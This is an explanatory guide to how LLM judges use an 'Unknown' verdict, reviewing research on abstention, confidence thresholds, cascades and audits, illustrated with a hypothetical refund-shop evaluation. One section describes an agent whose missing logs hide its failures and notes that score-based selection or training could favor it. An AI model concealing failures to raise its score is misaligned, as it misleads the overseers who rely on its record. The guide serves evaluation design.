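Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested three small, fast models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) on 1,000 logic questions. Each question listed some facts and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion was true or false. Every question had a definite answer. Half the questions came from FLD, a set of artificial proofs of up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which uses ordinary English.

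When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano chose it on 69.4% of the FLD questions, and its accuracy there dropped from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding the option to four-choice exam questions in science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Ling and colleagues conclude that models often choose "Unknown" because the option is there, even when they can answer. They call this abstention inflation. But their accuracy measure counts every "Unknown" as a wrong answer. The table separates "Unknown" answers from wrong ones, which are calculated from the paper's other figures.

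| Per 100 logic questions | Correct | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false only | 79.4 | 20.6 | – |
| With "Unknown" | 59.5 | 6.0 | 34.5 |

Allowing "Unknown" removed about 20 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. The models were right on 91% of the questions they still answered. If those answers were the same in both runs, the models had originally been right on only 58% of the questions they later marked "Unknown", where guessing would give 50%. So they mostly used "Unknown" for questions they had found hard.

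### Whether the models knew the answers

The paper's main evidence that the models knew the answers comes from asking them to choose between true and false after they had answered "Unknown". They were right about 66% of the time. That is better than chance but well below the 79.4% on all the questions, so an "Unknown" was some indication that a model was more likely to get the question wrong.

If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the share it knows, α, follows from its accuracy:

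0.66 = α + (1 − α) / 2, so α = 0.32

On that assumption, the models knew the answer to about a third of the questions they marked "Unknown" and would have guessed on the rest. If a judge did the same on items an expert could grade, all of its Unknowns would count as needless, but forcing it to grade those items would mostly produce guesses.

Ling and colleagues call the 32% a strict lower bound, but their follow-up also changed other things besides removing the option. It showed the model its earlier reasoning, asked it to pay more attention and stated that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". With that hint and a second attempt, a model might find a proof it had missed.

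The first comparison contains a weaker version of the same hint. A prompt that allows only "true" or "false" implies that one of them can be proved, which encourages a model that hasn't found a proof to keep looking. In one FLD question, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts to prove that "Kendra is presidential" when it had to choose between true and false. With "Unknown" available, it stopped after finding that no fact directly stated one of the steps it needed. The option led the model to miss a correct answer here, but the model didn't withhold an answer it had already worked out.

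The paper's other worked example is a reasoning error. The premises imply that Jack is human, and that he is either a human or a phone, so the conclusion that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that the premises didn't prove Jack was an iPhone, and answered "Uncertain". That answer follows from its reasoning, which showed only that the statement was unproven and missed the step that rules it out. Ling and colleagues, however, count this as reasoning that had reached "false".

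They also argue that the models' later layers override a correct answer formed earlier. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model, the probability of "Unknown" rose mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that they didn't measure whether the earlier layers contained the correct answer. An automatic classifier was used to check the three main models' reasoning on questions they had marked "Unknown". It found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite one in 37.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

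### What the random words show

Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed how often models chose the third option by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option causes the problem, whatever it is called. However, the FLD prompt still asked whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined", and the FOLIO prompt used "uncertain", so a model could work out what the strange word meant. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

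The experiment suggests that renaming the option won't reduce needless Unknowns, since "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no significant difference either. It doesn't show that models pick meaningless options.

The wording may also help explain why the exam questions were barely affected. The researchers only added "E. Unknown" to the exam questions' options, but for the logic questions they also changed the instruction to mention a third possibility. The tasks differ too, because a set of facts can easily leave a conclusion unsettled, while an exam question normally has one right choice. The lettered options don't explain the difference, since adding them to the logic questions changed little.

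The models used "Unknown" much more often when it was correct. On 600 other questions whose facts didn't settle the conclusion, they chose it 85.1% of the time, so their unsupported-grade rate was 14.9%. Their needless-Unknown rate was 34.5%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, 71% of their Unknowns would be justified. If only one question in ten lacked an answer, about 22% would be.

### What this suggests about judges

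These models, like those in AbstentionBench, were answering questions, so applying the result to judges is an inference. But the identity criterion has a similar structure. The judge has to find the details the customer gave, compare two of them with the account record and check that this happened before the refund. If any step is hard to find in a long log, a judge that can answer "Unknown" may do so instead of continuing to look. The FLD results are consistent with this, since the models chose "Unknown" more often as proofs got longer. Criteria that require several records are a good place to start looking for needless Unknowns.

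Asking the judge why it answered "Unknown" may not help. When Ling and colleagues asked models whether a question had been too difficult for them or was impossible to answer, the models answered that it was impossible 94.6% to 100% of the time. A judge offered both "missing evidence" and "cannot judge" might therefore rarely choose the second. Repeating the request may not help much either, since on 66% of the questions a model had marked "Unknown", it answered "Unknown" again in all three further runs.

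Larger judges may be less affected. The researchers tested four sizes of Gemma 4 before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made all four more accurate. It also made the two smaller models much more likely to answer "Unknown", while the two larger ones, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, chose it about as often as before.

The exact figures for the three commercial models warrant some caution because Ling and colleagues used versions that a partner company hosted on its own hardware. They report that these versions perform very differently from the public ones.

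### When software turns a grade into "Unknown"

Many systems check a judge's reply before recording it. The refund shop's software might require the judge to cite an entry in the tool log for every pass, and change the verdict to "Unknown" if the judge cites only a message. A team that sees only the final verdict would think the judge had declined to grade.

The research group that tested judges on claims without their evidence has measured how often this happens. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, had Qwen 3.5 9B judge 293 claims and then applied four rules to its replies:

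- A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge itself marked as pointing that way, with enough confidence.
- A "supported" verdict needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the whole claim.
- If the judge marks passages on both sides, it has to answer "conflicting", and it can't answer "conflicting" otherwise.
- If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks who said what and when.

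A verdict that broke a rule became "not enough information". In the main test, 34 claims that should have been labeled supported or refuted ended with that verdict. For 33 of them, the judge had all the evidence the datasets' annotators had marked as necessary. The judge itself had answered "not enough information" on 15 of those 33, and a rule had changed its verdict on the other 18.

The check on who said what caused eight of the 18, and in seven of those the judge's verdict had been correct. The check was easy to trigger by accident. For example, it ran on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. In five other cases, the judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The software detected the contradiction but could only change the verdict to "not enough information". Sending the reply back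 to the judge might have recovered the right answer.

The judge's own 15 abstentions seem to come from the judge requiring stronger evidence than the annotators did. For example, it wouldn't accept a passage calling a film science fiction as evidence that the film wasn't horror. Claude proposed these explanations and no person validated them, but the division into 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

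With other judges, the rules usually caused a smaller share of these verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical evidence for each claim. Of 476 "not enough information" verdicts on claims that should have been supported or refuted, 391 were the judges' own and 85 came from the rules. Some of the 391 may have been justified, because the researchers didn't check whether the evidence in this comparison was complete. The rules' effect ranged from a net gain of four correct verdicts for one judge to a net loss of 15 for another.

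### How to log the two separately

Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording the verdict before and after these checks. The refund shop should also save the name of any rule that changed it. Here is what the log might show for four transcripts:

| Judge's verdict | Rule applied | Final verdict | Expert label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | None | Unknown | Pass | The judge gave a needless Unknown |
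| Pass | No log entry cited | Unknown | Pass | The rule created a needless Unknown |
| Pass | No log entry cited | Unknown | Unknown | The rule prevented an unsupported grade |
| Unreadable reply | None | Failed run | Pass | Technical failure |

The shop can then calculate the needless-Unknown rate twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the final verdicts, to see how much the rules added. It should do the same for the unsupported-grade rate, because a rule that creates a few needless Unknowns may be worth keeping if it stops many unsupported passes. It should also count unreadable replies separately, so that formatting faults aren't mistaken for caution.

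The first row requires a change to the prompt or the criterion, and the second requires a change to the rule. In the second case the judge had already reached the right verdict, so telling it to be less cautious would not help.

### Measuring both errors in clinical agents

Models can answer Unknown too often on some questions and too rarely on others. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agents searched the records themselves and answered yes, no, or one of two indeterminate verdicts, one for missing data and the other for medical ambiguity.

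The benchmark scores over-commitment and over-abstention, which correspond to the unsupported-grade rate and the needless-Unknown rate. The table shows both for five of the agents, each identified by its model.

| Model | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 16.5% |
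| MiniMax M3 | 55.3% | 10.5% |

Across all 16 agents, over-commitment ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% and over-abstention from 7.3% to 16.5%. Every agent had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that all of them abstain too little.

The percentages are consistent with a set of 150 questions that needed an indeterminate verdict and 600 that didn't. With that split, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have given 32 unsupported answers and 67 needless Unknowns, and needless Unknowns would be the more common error for seven of the 16 agents. A low rate of needless Unknowns can still produce many errors when most items are gradable, as they would be in the refund shop.

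Comparing both rates also shows whether one model is better at recognising missing evidence or just more cautious. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than Claude Sonnet 5 on both, so telling it to be more or less cautious probably wouldn't close the gap. GPT-5.5 gave fewer needless Unknowns than Gemini 3.1 Pro but more unsupported answers, so the choice between them depends on which error does more harm.

In one case, a patient with liver disease had abdominal fluid that nobody had tested for infection. Without that test, the record was not enough to determine what had caused the patient's confusion, but 13 of the 16 agents still answered yes or no. Seven claimed infection had been ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol noted the missing test and still answered "no", much as some of Xu's judges picked a side after finding evidence against it.

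These agents weren't judges, and some of their errors came from poor searching. A judge with the log in its prompt doesn't have to search. The reference verdicts came mostly from a vote of three AI models. Clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 verdicts checked, but they had read the models' reports first. Two of the voting models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested against these verdicts, which may have improved their scores.

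### A paired test on 100 transcripts

Suppose the refund shop has its judge grade 100 transcripts twice, once with the "Unknown" option and once without it. The shop's managers can grade 80 of them from the material the judge receives. The other 20 are missing the part of the log needed to grade them.

| | Without "Unknown" | With "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong grades | 8 | 4 |
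| Unsupported grades | 20 | 5 |
| Justified Unknowns | – | 15 |
| Needless Unknowns | – | 12 |

The unsupported-grade rate falls from 100% to 25%, and the needless-Unknown rate is 15% (12 of 80). If the judge's other grades stayed the same, the 12 needless Unknowns replaced eight correct grades and four wrong ones. Its original grades were therefore right on 67% of those 12 transcripts, compared with 94% of the gradable transcripts it still graded. As with the logic questions, the judge tended to answer Unknown on harder items.

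Whether the option is an improvement depends on what each error costs. Write w for the cost of a wrong grade, s for an unsupported grade and u for an Unknown, which a manager has to review:

cost without the option = 8w + 20s

cost with the option = 4w + 5s + 27u

The Unknown option is worth having if 4w + 15s is greater than 27u. If wrong and unsupported grades carry the same penalty, that penalty has to be more than about 1.4 times the penalty for a review. The table gives the total penalty for other values, with the penalty for one review set to 1.

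| Cost of a wrong grade | Cost of an unsupported grade | Total without "Unknown" | Total with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 36 |
| 2 | 2 | 56 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 52 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 47 |

How much harm an unsupported grade does depends on what the shop uses the grades for. If the shop needs proof that every customer was verified, a lucky guess is as bad as a wrong grade. If it only wants to know roughly how often agents run the check, guesses that usually turn out right may do little harm. In the last row they do none, and the Unknown option isn't worth the extra reviews, even though a wrong grade costs five times as much as a review.

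All of Ling and colleagues' 1,000 main questions had an answer, so every "Unknown" was needless. By the same calculation, though, the option removed enough wrong answers to be worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times as bad as an Unknown.

Whether the "Unknown" option is worthwhile also depends on the share of items that lack evidence. Suppose each wrong or unsupported grade counts as much as two reviews, and the judge's error rates stay the same. Measured in reviews, the option saves an average of 0.10 in wrong grades on each gradable transcript but adds 0.15 in reviews, a net loss of 0.05. On each transcript without its log, it saves 0.75. The option is then worthwhile only if more than about 6% of transcripts lack the evidence. A shop that fixes its software so that the log is almost always there may be better off without the option.

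For a fair test, the two prompts should differ only in the option and its definition. Neither should suggest that every transcript can be graded, since that could push the judge towards a verdict. The result applies only to the wording tested, because definitions and warnings can greatly change how often judges use an option, as Xu found with "conflicting".

One hundred transcripts give only rough estimates. The 95% interval runs from 11% to 47% for the unsupported-grade rate and from 9% to 24% for the needless-Unknown rate. If both rates are at the upper end, and wrong and unsupported grades are still weighted as two reviews each, the Unknown option might no longer be worth offering. A team whose weights put it near the break-even point needs more transcripts, especially ones without their logs.

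## Counting Unknown verdicts and sending them on

A team that keeps the Unknown option has to decide how those verdicts affect its reported score and what happens to the transcripts afterwards.

### How the counting rule changes the score

Suppose the judge grades 200 refund transcripts on the identity check. It passes 119, fails 51 and marks 30 Unknown.

| What the shop does with the 30 Unknowns | Calculation | Pass rate |
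|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 119 / 170 | 70% |
| Counts them as fails | 119 / 200 | 59.5% |
| Counts them as passes | 149 / 200 | 74.5% |
| Has experts grade them, and 12 pass | 131 / 200 | 65.5% |

If the judge's 170 grades are right, the true pass rate must be between 59.5% and 74.5%. The range is 15 points wide because 15% of the verdicts are Unknown. Leaving the Unknowns out assumes that they would pass at the same 70% rate as the rest, which would mean 21 passes among them instead of 12. That assumption fails when the evidence is missing for a reason related to the agent's work, because an agent that skipped a step may also have left no record of it.

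The managers can narrow the range without grading all 30. If they grade ten chosen at random and pass four, the best estimate is again 65.5%, and the 95% interval for those ten puts the overall rate between about 62% and 70%. Whichever rule the shop chooses, it should publish the number of Unknowns next to the pass rate so that readers can apply a different rule.

### Why dropping Unknowns rewards missing evidence

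The choice of rule matters most when the shop compares two systems. The three agents below each verified 140 of 200 customers. Agent A keeps complete logs. Agent B stops logging in 40 of its 60 failures, so the judge can't tell whether it ran the check. Agent C logs everything, but a fault in the shop's software loses 40 of its logs at random.

| | Pass | Fail | Unknown | Pass rate, Unknowns left out | Pass rate, Unknowns as fails |
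|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 140 | 60 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Agent B | 140 | 20 | 40 | 87.5% | 70% |
| Agent C | 112 | 48 | 40 | 70% | 56% |

Leaving out Unknowns gives agent B 17.5 extra points for hiding its failures, even if it doesn't hide them on purpose. A developer who tries several versions of the agent and keeps the highest-scoring one could end up with B by accident, and training with the score as the reward would also favor agents like B.

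Counting Unknowns as fails removes that advantage but penalises agent C for somebody else's fault. A reasonable compromise is to count an Unknown as a fail when the agent was responsible for leaving the record, and to exclude it when the shop's software lost the record.

Comparisons between judges have a similar problem. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges, they used only the items that both had graded. The shop could do the same with agents that handled the same customers, but this corrects the comparison only if the agents tend to fail with the same customers. If A's failures are spread evenly over the customers, A still scores 70% on the 160 that remain, against B's 87.5%. Xu divides each system's errors by the total number of claims and compares systems only at similar coverage, so that no system looks better just because it answered fewer claims.

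### How Autorubric scores "cannot assess"

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source framework for grading with rubrics. Its judges can return "cannot assess", and the developer chooses one of four ways to count that verdict. Each criterion has a weight, and an output's score is:

score = (sum of value × weight) / (sum of positive weights)

The value is 1 if a criterion is met and 0 if it isn't. Criteria with negative weights act as penalties, and the framework keeps the result between 0 and 1.

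For example, the judge might be unable to assess the identity check (weight 10) in a refund transcript where the agent explained the refund (weight 6) but didn't offer a follow-up (weight 4).

| Strategy | Treatment of the identity check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP, the default | Removes the criterion and its weight | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| ZERO or FAIL | Gives no credit but keeps the weight | 6/20 = 0.30 |
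| PARTIAL, at half credit | Gives 5 of the 10 points | 11/20 = 0.55 |

ZERO and FAIL may differ on penalty criteria, where a value of zero would mean no deduction. PARTIAL gives half credit, which is accurate only if about half of the items marked Unknown would pass.

The default can give strange results when few or no criteria remain. If the judge couldn't assess the follow-up either, SKIP would raise the score from 0.60 to a perfect 1.00, because only the explanation would be left. If the judge also couldn't assess the explanation, the score would drop to 0, which the framework assigns when no criteria remain. A team that uses SKIP should therefore require the judge to assess a minimum share of the weight before the score counts.

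Autorubric's default prompt also discourages the verdict. It tells judges to use "cannot assess" rarely, for cases such as missing attachments or garbled text, and not when they can make a reasonable inference. It also allows context or tone to satisfy a criterion implicitly. That suits criteria such as politeness, but a judge could take "Thanks, you're verified" as implicit proof of the identity check.

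### Where to send an Unknown

When a judge returns Unknown, the team can fetch the missing evidence and run the judge again, send the item to a stronger judge or a human expert, or leave it unresolved. The best choice depends on why the judge returned Unknown.

| Reason for the Unknown | Where to send it | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The log is missing or cut off | Software that fetches the log, then the same judge | Leave it open |
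| Two records conflict | An expert | Leave it open |
| The log is complete, but the judge couldn't grade from it | A stronger judge | An expert |
| The criterion doesn't apply | Nowhere; leave it out of the pass rate | – |

If the transcript is missing a log, fetching the log should come first, since that may take only a database query. A stronger judge wouldn't help, because it would get the same incomplete transcript.

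Fetching more evidence rarely settles a conflict between two records, but a record that explains the conflict sometimes can. For example, if the identity tool reports a match but the account shows a different postcode, the account's change history may show that the customer moved a week after the refund. The search has to target that history, because another copy of either conflicting record would add nothing.

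The shop shouldn't rely on the judge to report the reason for an Unknown verdict, since Ling and colleagues found that models tend to call a question impossible when it was just too hard for them. Software can check whether the prompt contained the complete log. If it did, the transcript should go to a stronger judge, whatever reason the first one gave.

Leaving an item open is sometimes sensible. If 2% of transcripts are Unknown and the shop only wants a monthly pass rate, those transcripts can change the rate by at most two percentage points, and the managers' time is probably better spent elsewhere. But if the shop uses the verdict to decide whether to investigate a particular refund, somebody has to look at the transcript.

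### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

Software can also assign "Unknown" for the judge by withholding any grade when the judge's confidence is below a threshold. Xu traces this idea to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, which showed that a system should decline to answer when no answer is probable enough.

What counts as probable enough depends on the costs. Suppose a manager's review costs $2 and a wrong grade costs $10. If the judge is 70% sure of its verdict, accepting it has an expected cost of 0.3 × $10 = $3, so a review is cheaper. At 90%, the expected cost is only $1, so the shop should accept the grade. With u for the cost of a review, w for the cost of a wrong grade and c for the judge's confidence, the shop should accept the grade when:

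(1 − c) × w < u, or c > 1 − u/w

Here the threshold is 80%. If a wrong grade costs less than twice as much as a review, the threshold falls below 50%, and the judge should grade everything, because the more likely of two verdicts always has a probability of at least 50%.

Wrong passes and wrong fails often have different costs, which leads to two thresholds. If a wrong pass costs $20 and a wrong fail $4, the judge should pass a transcript when the probability of a pass is above 90%, fail it when the probability is below 50%, and send anything in between to a manager. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an open-source worked example, finds two such thresholds for a simulated judge that scores whether an answer contains a hallucination and abstains when it is uncertain.

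A threshold lets the shop adjust how many items it reviews without rewriting the prompt. But it doesn't prevent unsupported grades. If agents run the identity check 95% of the time, a well-calibrated judge without the log can be 95% confident that a given agent ran it. Chow's rule accepts that pass, which is correct if the shop wants few wrong grades. If it wants proof for every customer, it still needs the verbal option, with a definition of what counts as evidence.

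The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If a judge is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the shop will accept grades with an expected cost of $3 to avoid reviews that cost $2.

### How expert labels can guarantee a level of agreement

The usual solution is to set the threshold on items that people have already labelled. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version of this for LLM judges that comes with a statistical guarantee. Their judges predicted which of two answers or summaries most people would prefer. The method works as follows:

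1. Run the judge on the labelled items, and record its verdict and confidence for each.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate, using the exact binomial distribution.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and keep the last one before the limit exceeds the permitted rate.

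With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge will agree with people on at least a fraction 1 − α of the new items it grades, where α is the permitted disagreement rate and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

The table applies this to the refund shop at three of the thresholds. The shop allows disagreement with its managers on 10% of graded transcripts and wants 95% confidence.

| Threshold | Labelled transcripts above it | Disagreements | Upper limit |
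|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 (1.7%) | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 (4.0%) | 8.9% |
| 0.85 | 120 | 8 (6.7%) | 11.7% |

The shop would choose 0.90, because at 0.85 the measured disagreement is below 10% but the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. Even a judge that never disagreed would need at least 29 labelled transcripts above the threshold to meet this target.

Jung and colleagues showed how much this safety margin matters. They aimed for 90% agreement on a set of summaries, used 500 labelled items to set the thresholds, and allowed a 10% chance of failure. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

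| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo judges only when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a threshold set on the labels but no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges in turn, with thresholds that include the margin | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two methods judged almost the same share of summaries, but more than half of the runs without the margin missed the target. The last method is a cascade, in which a cheap judge grades the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. This cascade tried Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4 Turbo, and abstained if none was confident enough. On a set of chatbot conversations, another cascade reached over 80% agreement while judging 79.1% of the items, and the cheaper models made 88.1% of those judgments.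 GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement on that set.

Coverage depends on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues found that judges' token probabilities and stated confidence both greatly overstated the judges' accuracy. They instead prompted the judge several times, each time with a few labelled examples from a different annotator, and averaged its probabilities. On one dataset, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its accuracy from 22 to 10 percentage points.

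The guarantee holds only if new items come from the same source as the labelled ones, so a new version of the support agent can invalidate it. It also applies only to the average, so when failures are rare, a judge can meet it without catching any of them. The shop still has to measure the true-fail rate on the transcripts that the judge grades.

### Searching for evidence before abstaining

A judge may be uncertain only because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) added a web search before the judge abstains. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions were correct, without a reference answer. If the judge's uncertainty was below one threshold, the system accepted the verdict. Otherwise it searched the web for the question, gave the judge the top three results and asked again. It accepted the new verdict if the uncertainty was below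 another threshold, and abstained if not.

The researchers chose the two thresholds together to accept as many verdicts as possible while keeping the upper limit on the error rate below a target. They tested four small open models as judges on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives the coverage of one judge, Qwen3-14B, when the researchers allowed up to 20% of accepted verdicts to be wrong.

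| Dataset | Qwen3-8B's answers, no search | Qwen3-8B's answers, with search | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, no search | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 14% | 81% | 12% | 51% |
| PopQA | 15% | 100% | 15% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 35% | 86% | 24% | 53% |

Searching helped most where the judge had been least able to grade from memory, but for 14% to 29% of the answers the search results made the judge less certain. Average error rates stayed at or below the target for every judge and dataset, though a 20% target allows one wrong verdict in five. With a 5% target, the same judge graded only 21% of Qwen3-8B's answers on TriviaQA and 2% on HotpotQA. *SCOPE* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, had criticised methods with cautious limits of this kind for meeting their targets by rejecting a large share of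 items.

The guarantee is also narrower than the results suggest. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs and picks the best on the same labelled items, so some pairs will look safe by chance. Badshah and colleagues also tried a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs. In the main results, the "correct" labels came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference, so the guarantee covers only agreement with that model. Nobody reviewed the items on which the judge abstained.

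Web pages change, which could make old thresholds unsafe. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later on two datasets, most of the top results had changed, but error rates stayed below the target and coverage changed by at most six points. The refund shop would query for the missing log instead of searching the web. It would need its own labelled transcripts to set the thresholds, because a log settles the identity check far more directly than a web page settles a trivia question.

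### Deferring when repeated runs disagree

When a model doesn't give access to token probabilities, a team can run the judge several times and treat disagreement between runs as a sign of uncertainty. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions ten times each. The system kept a grade only if a required share of the runs agreed, and otherwise left the answer for a human. The researchers raised that share from 55% to 95%.

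| Grading scheme | Required agreement | Coverage | Accuracy on graded answers | Wrong grades per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% | 22 |
| Correct or incorrect | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 16 |
| Five categories | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% | 38 |
| Five categories | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% | 19 |

The last column follows from the other two. With two categories, the stricter rule deferred about 13 more answers per hundred and removed six wrong grades, so the judge had been right on only about half of the additional deferred answers. The system therefore chose well which answers to defer, and the extra reviews are worthwhile if avoiding a wrong grade is worth more than about two reviews. The ratio is nearly the same with five categories.

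But 16 wrong grades per hundred remained even when nearly all ten runs had to agree. Repeating the question reveals only uncertainty that changes the judge's answer from run to run. If the judge misreads the rubric in the same way every time, all ten runs will agree on the wrong grade. The method also costs ten times as much as a single run.

### When confidence doesn't reveal the error

Confidence is least useful when a judge ignores part of the evidence. Xu's panel was nearly as confident when it wrongly picked a side on conflicting claims (0.902 on average) as when it was right on one-sided ones (0.933). This difference is too large to be chance, but it is still too small to be useful. A threshold of 0.90 removed 12 of the 28 wrong verdicts on conflicting claims, along with 13 of the 78 correct ones on one-sided claims. The trade-off would be much worse in ordinary data, where conflicts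 are rarer. At the same rates, the threshold would remove about 56 correct verdicts from AVeriTeC's development set and only three wrong ones on conflicting claims.

Xu also tried adding a separate model call that checked each part of a claim for conflicting evidence and could overrule the panel. At about the same coverage, 20.0% of accepted verdicts were wrong, compared with 20.7% for the threshold alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

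Token probabilities can fail completely as a measure of confidence if the judge writes an explanation before its verdict. In 279 replies from one of Xu's judges, the probability of the verdict word was never below 0.99998. The explanation already contained the conclusion, so the verdict word only repeated it. A team planning to use these probabilities should first check that they vary between items.

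### What a cascade gains

Asking a stronger judge about uncertain items saves money more reliably than it improves accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades in which Jev or the Decider, the two models that return only probabilities, judged first and passed its least confident verdicts to a language model. On their nine datasets, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the threshold using the same items they scored. With more expensive language models as the second judge, the largest gain over the best single judge at either price was 1.7 points.

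A cascade can beat its second judge only on items that the first judge keeps and gets right, and that the second would have got wrong. Such items are rare when the judges make the same errors. The best Jev cascade for each dataset with graded levels had at most 14. The Decider's cascades gained little for a different reason. The Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine datasets.

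With a threshold chosen on separate items, Jev's cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine datasets. But on seven of the nine, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half the cost, which may be enough to justify using one.

The much larger gains that Jung and colleagues reported are consistent with this result. Their cascade could abstain, and they measured agreement only on the items it judged, whereas the cascades with Jev and the Decider had to grade every item. A team that wants more accurate grades should therefore expect a larger improvement from sending the hardest items to experts than from adding another language model.

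### Auditing the grades as well as the Unknowns

If experts review only the Unknowns, they will never see the judge's confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend human review when several judges disagree, but this misses the errors that judges share. Judges share confident errors especially often, so many of these errors would remain after a cascade or a panel of judges.

The shop should therefore also have its managers grade a random sample of the transcripts that the judge passed or failed, without showing them its verdicts. In the example of 200 transcripts, suppose they check 40 of the 119 passes and find four wrong, then check 17 of the 51 fails and find one wrong. At those rates, about 12 of the 119 passes and three of the 51 fails are wrong.

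| | Passes |
|---|---|
| Judge's passes | 119 |
| Wrong passes, estimated from the audit | −12 |
| Wrong fails, estimated from the audit | +3 |
| Unknowns that experts passed | +12 |
| Estimated total | 122 of 200 (61%) |

Reviewing the Unknowns alone gave 65.5%. The audit lowers the estimate by another 4.5 points, although the judge had not marked any of the audited transcripts Unknown. The correction is rough because the samples are small, but the shop can combine several weeks of audits as long as the agent, the judge and the prompt stay the same.

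The audit sample has to be random, and the shop should keep its results separate from the reviews of Unknowns. Unknowns tend to be harder than other transcripts, so mixing the two would give a misleading error rate for the grades the judge does give. A regular audit also shows whether a threshold still works. If the audit finds more disagreement with the accepted grades than the shop allowed, the shop should stop using that threshold and set a new one on fresh labels.
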